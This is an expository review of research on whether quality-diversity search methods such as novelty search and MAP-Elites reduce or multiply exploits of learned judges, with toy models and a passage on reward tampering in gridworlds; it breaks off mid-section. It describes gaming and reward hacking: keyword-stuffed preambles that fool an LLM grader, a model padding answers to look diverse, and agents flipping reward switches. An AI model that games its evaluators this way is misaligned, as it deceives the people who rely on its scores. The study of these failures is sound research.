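# Does quality-diversity search reduce or multiply the exploitation of learned judges?

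## Quality-diversity search, learned judges and the question between them

Quality-diversity search is a family of methods that look for a set of solutions that each score well and differ from one another. It grew out of evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programs copy promising candidates, change the copies at random and keep the better results. A quality-diversity method returns an archive of the best solution it found for each type, such as the fastest tall, heavy robot and the fastest short, light one, whereas most search methods return only the best candidate overall.

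Every quality-diversity method needs a score. The score may come from a formula, a physics simulator or a learned judge, which is a trained model whose output serves as the score. The judge can be an image classifier, a reward model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer) or a language model instructed to grade an essay. Learned judges make errors, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest tends to find solutions that the judge overrates. An archive might protect against this because it holds many different solutions, some of which may be good, but it might equally well collect many different overrated ones.

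The hope that quality-diversity search will reduce the exploitation of learned judges rests largely on experiments with simulated robots in mazes, where searching for variety worked better than searching for the goal. However, the score in those experiments had a property that learned judges often lack.

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that guiding a search with an objective function can keep it from reaching its goal. An objective function scores candidates by how close they seem to the goal, but the steps that lead to an ambitious goal often look like steps away from it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, which one escapes by pushing the fingers together, even though this seems to make matters worse. Pulling them apart is the most direct attempt, and it fails. Lehman and Stanley called such problems deceptive. In *Novelty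 Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they added that the more ambitious the goal, the less the slope of the score helps in deciding where to search next.

Their remedy, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, among the current population and an archive of past behaviours:

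$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Candidates in sparsely populated regions score high and reproduce. As a region fills up, new candidates there score lower, and the search shifts to other regions.

Lehman and Stanley simulated a robot with six range sensors and a compass-like sense of the goal's direction. A neural network steered the robot, and they searched for one that could reach the goal using NEAT, a method that evolves networks from simple to complex. They ran three versions of NEAT with the same settings. One rewarded robots for ending at a short straight-line distance from the goal, another rewarded them for ending where no earlier robot had ended, and a control assigned rewards at random. In the harder of the two mazes, blind alleys run toward the goal, and a robot has to pass through areas that score much lower on closeness to the goal to reach it.

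Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, no better than random rewards, which solved it in 4 of 40. On the easier maze, novelty search and goal-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for goal-based search.

Lehman and Stanley tested for and found limits to this advantage. When they removed two outer walls, so that a robot could earn novelty indefinitely by wandering into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2 of 100, which was not a significant difference. Novelty search also depended heavily on which differences in behaviour were counted. It fell to 11 successes in 40 runs when they described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal.

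Novelty search chooses parents without looking at the goal, so a separate check has to detect when a robot gets there. Lehman and Stanley checked every candidate and counted a finish within five units of the goal as a solution, and this check was never wrong.

### MAP-Elites

Beyond this final check, novelty search has no notion of a good solution. MAP-Elites, now the standard quality-diversity algorithm, puts the score back but uses it only to choose between similar solutions. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, gave the full description. The user picks a score and a diversity measure, which is a handful of features such as height and weight, and cuts the range of each feature into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell. The algorithm generates a batch of random solutions, files each one under its cell, and then repeats five steps:

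1. Pick a parent at random from the elites, the solutions that currently hold a cell.
2. Copy the parent and change the copy at random, or mix it with another elite.
3. Score the new solution.
4. Measure its features to find its cell.
5. Store it if the cell is empty. If an elite is already there, keep whichever of the two scores higher and discard the other.

A solution therefore competes only within its own cell, but its ancestors may come from anywhere in the archive. Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, then traced the ancestry of four elites and found that their lineages had crossed many regions of the map. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites also found better single solutions than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. They attributed this to deception in the retina task.

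Two numbers usually summarise an archive. Coverage is the share of fillable cells that contain a solution, however poor. The QD score adds up the elites' scores,

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ is the highest score found in cell $i$ of $t$ cells, and zero if the cell is empty. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, found a good illustration of why one needs more than coverage. Three of their MAP-Elites runs in a small maze filled all 1,024 cells and still reached QD scores of only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Many of the cells held robots that had never left the first trap.

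A single hard maze is weak evidence for a general claim. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) generated 100 mazes and ran each method on them with six random seeds. A robot earned one point for reaching the goal and otherwise partial credit for ending close to it in straight-line distance. For each method, they counted the mazes in which it returned a working solution and the mazes in which it found one at any point in the search.

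| Method | Returned a solution (%) | Came across a solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, a gradient-based reinforcement learner | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| Evolution strategy, reward only | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty only | 19.7 | 64.2 |
| Evolution strategy, reward and novelty | 21.9 | 63.5 |
| MAP-Elites, range over three diversity measures | 86.8–87.8 | same |
| Voronoi-Elites, range over four diversity measures | 89.5–94.2 | same |

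Voronoi-Elites is a variant without a grid. Whenever the archive exceeds its size limit, the algorithm removes the lower-scoring of the two most similar members. Feiden and Garcke also shrank the archive at regular intervals.

The right-hand column shows that the evolution strategies found a solution in around 60 per cent of mazes but then mostly lost it, even when they optimised only for novelty. This suggests that the archive helps partly by keeping solutions once they are found. A robot at the goal has the highest possible score, so nothing can displace it. A solution that a faulty judge mistakenly gives the top score is just as hard to displace.

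Feiden and Garcke also found that the QD score is a poor predictor of success. Among their MAP-Elites variants, the one that sorted robots by direction of travel had the highest QD score and the one that sorted them by final position had the lowest, yet both solved 86.8 per cent of the mazes.

### Learned judges and exploits

The designer wants true quality, as it would be measured by people, a reliable check or a real-world test. An exploit is a solution with low true quality that scores high because of an error in the judge.

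*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a prompt while a language model graded the written rationales the prompt produced. The grader gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer changed the prompt to make every rationale open with a fixed preamble full of them. This raised the grades without breaking any rule, although the preamble meant nothing. The paper also shows how easily a judge can seem reliable. After tuning, one judge agreed exactly with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

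Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a formal definition for process reward models, which grade a chain of reasoning step by step. Let $x$ be a worked solution, $\tau(x)$ an edited version of it, $S$ the judge's score between 0 and 1, and $q$ the truth about the final answer, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The gain from the exploit is

$$\ell = \max\bigl(0,\; S(\tau(x)) - S(x)\bigr) \quad \text{if } q(x)=1 \text{ and } q(\tau(x))=0,$$

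and zero otherwise. In words, the edit has turned a right answer into a wrong one and the score has gone up. The definition needs $q$, which has to come from outside the judge. For arithmetic that is easy. *EliteReplay* (2026), a method for training language models on varied solutions, relies on such a check throughout and admits an answer to its archive only after a verifier has accepted it. For an essay or a picture there is usually no cheap $q$, which is why people turn to a learned judge in the first place.

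### A misleading slope and a wrong score

Deception and exploitation can look alike because in both cases the search raises the score but reaches a useless result. However, they have different causes and need different remedies.

In a deceptive maze, straight-line distance to the goal misjudges robots that are still on the way, since a robot in a blind alley beside the goal outscores one halfway along the true route. But a robot at the goal outscores them both, so the difficulty is only in getting there, and any route will do. With an exploit, the highest scores are wrong. The judge scores a useless solution above good ones, so finding a good solution doesn't solve the problem.

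Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, distinguishes reward hacking from the problem of local optima. In his account, reward hacking occurs when a fitness function is badly specified and evolution maximises it in a way nobody wanted. He also notes that even a correct objective may have many local optima, so the search may settle on solutions the designer didn't intend. Earlier work by Lehman and Stanley blurs this distinction by saying that deception "reflects a fault in the objective function". That is true of the function's slope, but the function may still score finished solutions correctly.

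Falling over is a useful test case because both literatures discuss it. Lehman and Stanley describe a two-legged robot that scores well by falling as far forward as it can, which they call a dead end on the way to walking. Lehman recounts how Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s, rewarded forward motion and got tall rigid bodies that toppled or somersaulted forward. He classifies this as reward hacking. Which diagnosis fits depends on whether a walker would have covered more ground than any toppling tower. If so, the score was right and the search was stuck, and more variety might well have produced the walker. But if the tower beats every walker, improving the search only produces taller towers.

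With a learned judge, too, an exploit that scores below the best honest solution acts as a local optimum, and the maze results (39 runs out of 40, and 87 per cent of mazes) give some reason to think an archive will get past it. In those mazes the score was highest at the right solution, though following its increases could lead the search astray. The results are therefore not evidence that diversity helps when the score itself is wrong, as it is when an exploit scores above every honest solution.

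A rising score can mean that the solutions have improved or that the search is exploiting an error in the judge, and telling these apart requires a second measurement that the search is not given. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides one in a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, each with a reward visible to the agent and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. Pugh and colleagues did something similar in their mazes, where they steered the search by straight-line distance and computed the QD score afterwards from the shortest drivable route.

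### Two expectations

The argument that quality-diversity search protects against exploitation starts from Lehman and Stanley's view that pursuing the objective is itself the problem. A candidate gains nothing by fooling a judge whose score plays no part in selection, and a population spread over many behaviours is more likely to contain some genuine solutions than one that has converged on a single exploit. Lehman and Stanley were writing about dead ends, not faulty judges, so this extends their argument. *Reward tampering and evolutionary computation* (Nilsen, Nygaard and Ellefsen, 2023) applied the idea to agents that can interfere with their own reward. MAP-Elites adds another form of protection because, as Mouret and Clune point out, it keeps any improvement within a cell, however that cell compares with the others. A genuine solution with a middling score can therefore survive alongside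 an exploit with a very high score, provided the two fall in different cells.

The same mechanism could also multiply exploits. If an exploit can't displace an honest solution in another cell, it can't displace another exploit there either. An archive can therefore keep an exploit in every cell, while a search for a single winner keeps at most one.

Lehman relies on this and regards it as a virtue, as do Shihab and Afrin. Lehman proposes quality-diversity search as a way to expose hidden flaws in trained models, and cites the 2015 work of Nguyen and colleagues, who in a single run evolved a varied set of images that a neural network misidentified. Shihab and Afrin observe that an attack with a single objective tends to return many versions of one strategy, whereas an archive can reveal a whole repertoire. Someone testing a judge wants that repertoire, but someone looking for good solutions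 may get it without wanting it. Shihab and Afrin's method cannot show how often this happens, because their search deliberately selects for exploit gain. An ordinary archive selects for the judge's score, so it may fill with solutions that don't exploit the judge wherever those score well.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, which aims to keep inventing with no fixed end point. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective from the explicit incentives that drive the search. In ordinary optimisation the incentives translate the ideal fairly directly, but in open-ended search they are closer to a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that this indirectness makes the products harder to control. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025)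 states the same concern more strongly. Neither paper reports an experiment on it.

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark that gives MAP-Elites a list of desirable cells and a list of undesirable ones, then tests whether it can reach high scores in the desirable cells without discovering a high-scoring solution in the undesirable ones. This is sensible for hazards that researchers can name beforehand. It is less suited to exploits, because they can occur in desirable cells and nobody has a list of them. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and say that existing evidence does not settle whether creativity and control can be reconciled. Lehman likewise leaves open whether evolutionary methods raise different kinds of safety problems from mainstream machine learning.

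A reward for diversity can also be exploited. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a language model trained on school mathematics problems with one reward for correct final answers and another for variety. The model learned to make its responses look more diverse by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer. Requiring responses to resemble the question did not stop this, because the model switched to padding that was superficially on topic. The problem did not arise when a reward model graded the whole response, so in that setting the learned judge protected against exploitation of the diversity reward.

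### Four measures

Some of the disagreement between the two expectations is about what to count. At least four quantities are worth measuring, and they can diverge.

- **Whether the top-scoring solution is an exploit.** This matters most to anyone who will use only one solution, and it is the only measure that applies directly to a single-objective search that returns one winner.
- **What share of cells exploits hold.** This is the chance that an elite picked at random is worthless. It can be lower than exploit coverage, the share of cells in which the search has found at least one exploit, because a higher-scoring honest solution may have taken the cell back.
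- **How many kinds of exploit the search finds.** Fifty cells may contain fifty versions of one keyword trick, or fifty separate weaknesses.
- **Whether an honest solution survives.** One good elite is enough to pass, whatever fills the rest of the archive.

Suppose two searches each fill 100 cells with essays graded by a language model, and a panel of readers then reads them all. In archive A, 60 essays, including the highest scorer, use the same flattering preamble, and the other 40 are honest. In archive B, 95 essays, including the highest scorer, are honest, and the other five exploit five unrelated faults in the grader. B does far better on the top solution and on the share of cells exploited. It does worse on the number of kinds of exploit, with five to A's one, although someone looking for faults in the grader would much prefer B. Both archives pass the survival test because both contain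 honest essays. A single-objective search that returned one flattering essay would fail on survival and on the top solution, but it would have found only one kind of exploit, the same as A.

The QD score doesn't reflect any of this, because it is the sum of the judge's own scores. In OpenEvolve, a language model rewrites programs and a user-supplied evaluator scores them. A new program enters the archive only if it beats the one already in its cell. *GAE* (2026) notes that the QD score can never fall under this kind of update rule. If the evaluator is a faulty judge, every exploit that displaces a legitimate solution raises the QD score.

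An honest solution that survives in the archive is useful only if someone can identify it, and the judge can't be used for that because it ranked the exploits higher. In a maze, you can check which robot is at the goal, but with archive A, someone has to read the essays.

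## What choosing one winner per cell does to the judge's errors

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that a search's tendency to pick solutions its judge overrates is a form of the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. MAP-Elites in effect holds a separate auction in every cell. Each has fewer bidders than a single auction over the whole search would, but there are many more winners. Simple models show the combined effect of these two changes.

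### Ordinary errors

Suppose a candidate's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, where $q$ and $e$ are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for $n = 100$ and 3.85 for $n = 10{,}000$. The best of $n$ candidates has an expected score of $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. Quality and error enter the score in exactly the same way, so each makes up half of it:

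$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{best of } n] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[q \mid \text{best of } n] \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,m_n}{2} \;\approx\; 0.71\,m_n$$

After 10,000 evaluations, a single-objective search therefore returns a winner with an expected error of 2.72. An archive that spreads the same evaluations evenly over 100 cells keeps the best of 100 in each, and its elites have an expected error of 1.77. True quality rises by the same amounts, so the archive's elites are less inflated but also less good than the single winner, and error makes up half the score in both cases.

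A less accurate judge makes both the single winner and the elites worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the single winner has an expected error of 6.89 and a true quality of 1.72. The elites average an error of 4.49 and a true quality of 1.12.

The lower error comes entirely from choosing among fewer candidates. The error would be the same if the elites were all alike, and a single-objective search that stopped after 100 evaluations would also return a solution with an expected error of 1.77. With 10,000 candidates per cell, the expected error would be 2.72 in all 100 cells. The archive also doesn't help someone who only wants the top scorer, because the highest-scoring elite is the same solution that a single-objective search would have returned from the same 10,000 candidates.

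### Exploits that always win

With normal errors, picking the highest score still improves true quality. That stops being true if some candidates are exploits that outscore every honest solution. Suppose each new candidate independently has a chance $p = 0.001$ of being such an exploit. After $N$ evaluations, spread evenly over $C$ cells, the chance that the single winner is an exploit and the expected number of cells that exploits hold are

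$$1-(1-p)^{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C\left[1-(1-p)^{N/C}\right].$$

For an archive of 100 cells:

| Evaluations | Chance that the single winner is an exploit | Cells held by exploits, on average | Chance that some honest elite survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5 | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 63 | nearly 100% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 99.3 | 49% |

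At 10,000 evaluations, the single-objective search almost certainly returns an exploit, while an elite picked at random from the archive is an exploit less than 10 per cent of the time. The archive therefore reduces the chance of picking an exploit, but it multiplies the number of exploits kept, from one to nine or ten.

With a larger budget, the archive loses most of its advantage. At 100,000 evaluations exploits occupy most of the cells, and at 500,000 there is about an even chance that they occupy all of them. A finer grid delays this because each cell receives fewer candidates. At 500,000 evaluations, increasing the grid from 100 cells to 1,000 cuts the exploits' share of the archive from 99 to 39 per cent but raises their number from 99 to 394.

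These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real search, and could be too high or too low. MAP-Elites makes new candidates by altering its elites, so candidates are not independent. An exploit in one cell can lead to exploits in others, which would fill the archive with exploits faster. But exploits may be impossible in some cells, and those cells would never hold one, whatever the budget. Some exploits may score below the best honest solutions, which could then replace them.

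### Over-optimisation of reward models

Language-model researchers have measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger, though only for single winners. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard early study. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one. This is the same operation as choosing an elite from $n$ independent candidates for a cell. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the smaller models, and scored the selected answers with the large one.

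They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of all answers. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 8.21 for $n = 10{,}000$ and 3.62 for $n = 100$. The smaller figure also applies to an elite picked at random from an archive of equally filled cells.

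Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score followed a simple curve in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Quality rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, even as the small model's score keeps going up. The formula for this curve, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, also predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality began to fall later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

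Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues prove that with such errors, expected quality always rises with the score, and each gain in score is split between quality and error in proportion to their variances. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

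Their curve also shows when the archive's average elite would be better than the single winner. The value of $d$ is 1.90 for the elites and 2.87 for the winner. Because the curve is a symmetric parabola, the elites do better if true quality peaks below the midpoint, 2.38, which corresponds to picking the best of about 800. In that case, picking one winner from 10,000 evaluations goes too far past the peak. If the judge stays reliable under stronger selection, so that the peak is above 2.38, the archive's weaker selection gives up quality.

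That study used models from the GPT-3 series. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also fitted these methods, so dropping the reward model did not remove overoptimization.

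Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-$n$ and a broad class of similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem therefore allows quality to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, although they call the rise and fall inevitable. Because there is at most one turning point, they can search for the best $n$ if they have some measurements of true quality. In an archive, $n$ grows in every cell for as long as the search runs, so the user can limit it only by stopping early or adding cells.

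*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and proposes a way to prevent it. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicts them poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers the answer's score. With this correction, accuracy kept improving as $n$ grew. It is less clear whether the method would suit a search that deliberately looks for unusual solutions. A penalty that fell equally on everything in a cell would leave the choice of elite unchanged, so it would help only if it lowered the scores of exploits more than those of genuine solutions in the same cell.

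More training data for the judge helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for human raters. They derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, stronger selection gains nothing unless the judge has more data. Their experiments fit the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model), although plain $\log M$ fits almost as well (0.990).

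If a cell is treated like a prompt in this formula, dividing the search into cells also divides the judge's data. With 1,000 comparisons, the divergence limit for the whole search is 7.60, and the single winner's divergence is 8.21. For a cell that covers a hundredth of the possible answers, the limit is 3.04 and the elite's divergence is 3.62. Both exceed their limits by about 0.6. This is a pessimistic case because the theory assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about another, whereas a real judge can apply what it learned from one cell to the next.

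Retraining the judge during the search is another option. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

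### Heavy-tailed errors

The gain in true quality from selection depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger.

A candidate's score is its quality plus the judge's error. If both are standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 as from average quality and an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. If the error instead exceeds any value $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$, 1 in 100 candidates has an error above 10. An error above 5 is more common, at 1 in 25, but the even split also needs high quality, and only about 3 in 10 million candidates have a quality above 5. Almost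 every candidate with a very high score therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error.

Kwa and colleagues prove this in general. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average quality of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is sufficiently light, the average quality of those above the threshold rises without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit. Both results assume that error and quality are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this does not seem to hold in practice.

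In this heavy-tailed example, the average elite is better than the single winner as well as less inflated, whereas in the normal example it was only less inflated. The single winner of 10,000 has an expected error of about 177 and a true quality of about 0.03. The best of 100 in a cell has an expected error of about 18 and a true quality of about 0.3, which is still far below the 1.77 it would have with normal errors.

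Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score 16,000 answers from a chat model and 30,000 random strings. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, although one was ambiguous. Random samples contain few extreme values, so they also used an optimiser to search for high-scoring strings, and found only modest rewards. This is some reassurance about those two models, but light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors.

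They also note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. A bound limits the size of an error, but it doesn't make top marks for bad solutions any rarer. A judge that marks out of ten can still give a worthless solution a ten, and the exploits in the table above need only the top mark.

### Lucky elites

So far, each solution has had one fixed score, but in robotics the score often varies between trials because a sensor is noisy or the robot starts in a slightly different position. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a review of the field, warns that noise can lead to the "undeserved preservation" of solutions. MAP-Elites scores each solution only once, so a slow robot that a faulty sensor records as fast will take a cell and keep it unless a better or luckier robot displaces it. Over time, the stored scores drift further from what the elites can do. Noise in the diversity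 measure causes a similar problem by placing solutions in the wrong cells.

*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) measured the effect on a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a simulated six-legged robot, with random noise added to both the scores and the features. Under standard MAP-Elites, fewer than 20 per cent of elites were in the right cell. Averaging several evaluations of each solution helps, but $N$ evaluations reduce the standard deviation of the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many evaluations.

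Their alternative, the deep grid, keeps up to 50 solutions in each cell. To choose a parent, it picks a cell at random and then a solution within it, favouring higher scores. A new solution always enters its cell and, if the cell is full, replaces a random member regardless of score. A lucky solution therefore can't keep its place for ever, and its line survives in the cell only if its offspring land there and score well. The deep grid misjudged only about 20 per cent of cells. Its advantage in the total quality of the archive was smaller, because each cell holds weaker solutions alongside the good ones.

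Researchers estimate how much of an archive is due to luck by re-running every elite many times and building a corrected archive from the results. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) used the median of 512 repeats. On a simulated two-legged walker, standard MAP-Elites ended up with a lower corrected QD score than a version that only tried random solutions. Standard MAP-Elites had been making small changes to its elites and testing these near-copies until one scored well by luck.

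They also found that averaging a fixed number of evaluations can hold back the search, because it rejects unreliable early solutions that might have led to good ones. Averaging did no better than standard MAP-Elites on the six-legged robot or on Ant, a four-legged one. Archive-sampling, which admits solutions after one evaluation and then re-tests the whole archive every generation, did much better on Ant. The deep grid did best on the simpler tasks but did poorly on Ant.

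The remedies also rank differently across studies. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022), evaluating each solution ten times led to a significantly smaller loss of QD score on re-testing than standard MAP-Elites on every task. The deep grid lost nearly as much as the standard version. The good results for deep grids come mostly from tasks where the noise is simple and the same for every solution.

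*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two remedies. Its method uses a quarter of its evaluations to re-test elites and keeps up to eight solutions per cell, so that another can replace an elite whose score turns out to have been lucky. It beat all earlier methods on Ant and matched the best of them on every other task. Adding the same procedure to PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses reinforcement learning to improve its solutions, raised the corrected QD score on all three tasks tested without increasing the total number of evaluations.

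### Errors that re-evaluation leaves in place

All of these remedies work because luck changes from one evaluation to the next. A learned judge also makes errors that stay the same. Write the score from the $k$-th evaluation as

$$s_k = q + b + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $b$ is the judge's consistent error about this solution and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise, new each time. Averaging $K$ evaluations divides the variance of the noise by $K$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. The table returns to the best of 100 candidates with a total error variance of 1, and supposes that the search evaluates every candidate many times before choosing.

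| Share of the error variance that is random | Expected error of the elite | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 2.51 |
| Half | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| None | 1.77 | 1.77 |

An image classifier normally gives a picture the same score every time, so it belongs in the bottom row, and repeated evaluation has no effect. A language model that samples its answers falls somewhere in between.

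Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, apply these remedies to an archive of stories graded by GPT-4. They keep three evaluations for each entry, compare medians, and re-test 10 per cent of the elites in every generation. This guards against a story that got one overly high grade by chance, but not against a style that GPT-4 overrates every time, or against the keyword-filled preamble that fooled the grader in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*.

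Re-testing elites would change the earlier exploit example only slightly, because every exploit the search found would pass every re-test. If a quarter of the 10,000 evaluations were used for re-tests, exploits would hold about 7.2 cells instead of 9.5, but only because the search would try fewer new candidates.

For the same reason, the corrected archive doesn't help find exploits. Running a robot 512 times works because the designer wants to know its typical performance. But a classifier gives the same picture the same score every time, so the corrected QD score would equal the original even if every elite were an exploit.

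Averaging the scores of several separately trained judges can reduce $b$, but only the part that the judges don't share. The shared part may be large. Gao and colleagues used one reward model in place of people, and they mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real human ratings.

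## How the diversity measure decides whether honest solutions survive

Re-testing elites and averaging several judges both leave some of the judges' errors uncorrected, so an exploit that outscores every honest solution will take any cell it lands in. An honest solution can then survive only in a cell that no such exploit reaches. The diversity measure, which the user has to choose before the search starts, determines which cells those are, if any.

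### An example with two cells

Suppose a language model marks essays out of ten. The best honest essays get 8, and any essay with a certain keyword-filled preamble gets 9, however bad the rest of it is. A search generates 10,000 essays, about ten of which have the preamble. Its archive has only two cells.

If one cell holds history essays and the other holds science essays, the preamble works equally well in both. About five exploits land in each cell, and one is enough to make the cell's elite an exploit. The chance that a given cell receives none is below 1 per cent, so both elites will almost certainly be exploits.

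Now suppose that one cell holds short essays and the other holds long ones, and that the preamble makes any essay long. All ten exploits land in the long cell. The short cell keeps an honest essay no matter how long the search runs, because that essay never competes with an exploit that scores 9.

A long search can displace an honest essay even when few exploits fit its cell. If one exploit in a hundred is short enough for the short cell, an honest essay there has a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 evaluations, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100,000.

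Length doesn't indicate quality in this example. It protects honest essays only because this exploit happens to need extra words, and an exploit that worked in one sentence would fill both cells. True quality is the only measure certain to separate exploits from honest solutions.

### Reward tampering in two gridworlds

Nilsen and colleagues tested whether diversity preserves honest solutions in two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In both tasks, an agent can interfere with its own reward, which yields more reward than doing what the designers intended. The agent makes 100 moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. The search has access only to the reward, while a hidden safety score measures how well the agent did the intended task.

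In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent earns a point for every step the diamond is in the goal area and loses a point for each rock there. The intended solution is to push the diamond into the goal and leave the three rocks outside, which gives a reward and a safety score of up to 93. But the grid has two switches that reverse the sign of the reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. An agent that steps on the rock switch and then pushes everything into the goal can earn a reward of up to 300.

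In Tomato Watering, the agent waters dry plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants appear watered to the agent. All of them appear watered when it stands on one particular square, so an agent that goes straight there and stays earns the maximum reward of about 54 without watering the garden. Reinforcement learners trained directly on the safety score reach about 15.

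In both tasks, therefore, an exploit earns the highest reward, as it does when a learned judge scores an exploit above every honest solution. The tasks differ in how hard the exploit is to find. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering takes more skill than the intended behaviour, but in Tomato Watering every algorithm that used the reward found the maximum reward within 100 evaluations.

Leike and colleagues, who built the tasks, had already trained two standard reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, on the wider set. Both learned to earn the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure in tasks where the two conflict. Nilsen and colleagues ran four evolutionary algorithms instead, ten times each, with a million evaluations per run:

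- **NEAT** selects for reward. It also protects networks with unusual structures, but takes no account of how differently they behave.
- **Novelty search** ignores the reward and selects for unusual behaviour.
- **Novelty search with local competition**, an early quality-diversity algorithm, keeps a new agent if it behaves differently enough from the others or earns more than those most similar to it.
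- **MAP-Elites** keeps the agent with the highest reward in each cell.

For the last three, they compared a task-specific diversity measure with a generic one. In Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific measure was the final positions of the diamond and the three rocks. In Tomato Watering, it was the number of plants watered and the number of different squares visited. Neither of these two measures recorded whether the agent had tampered.

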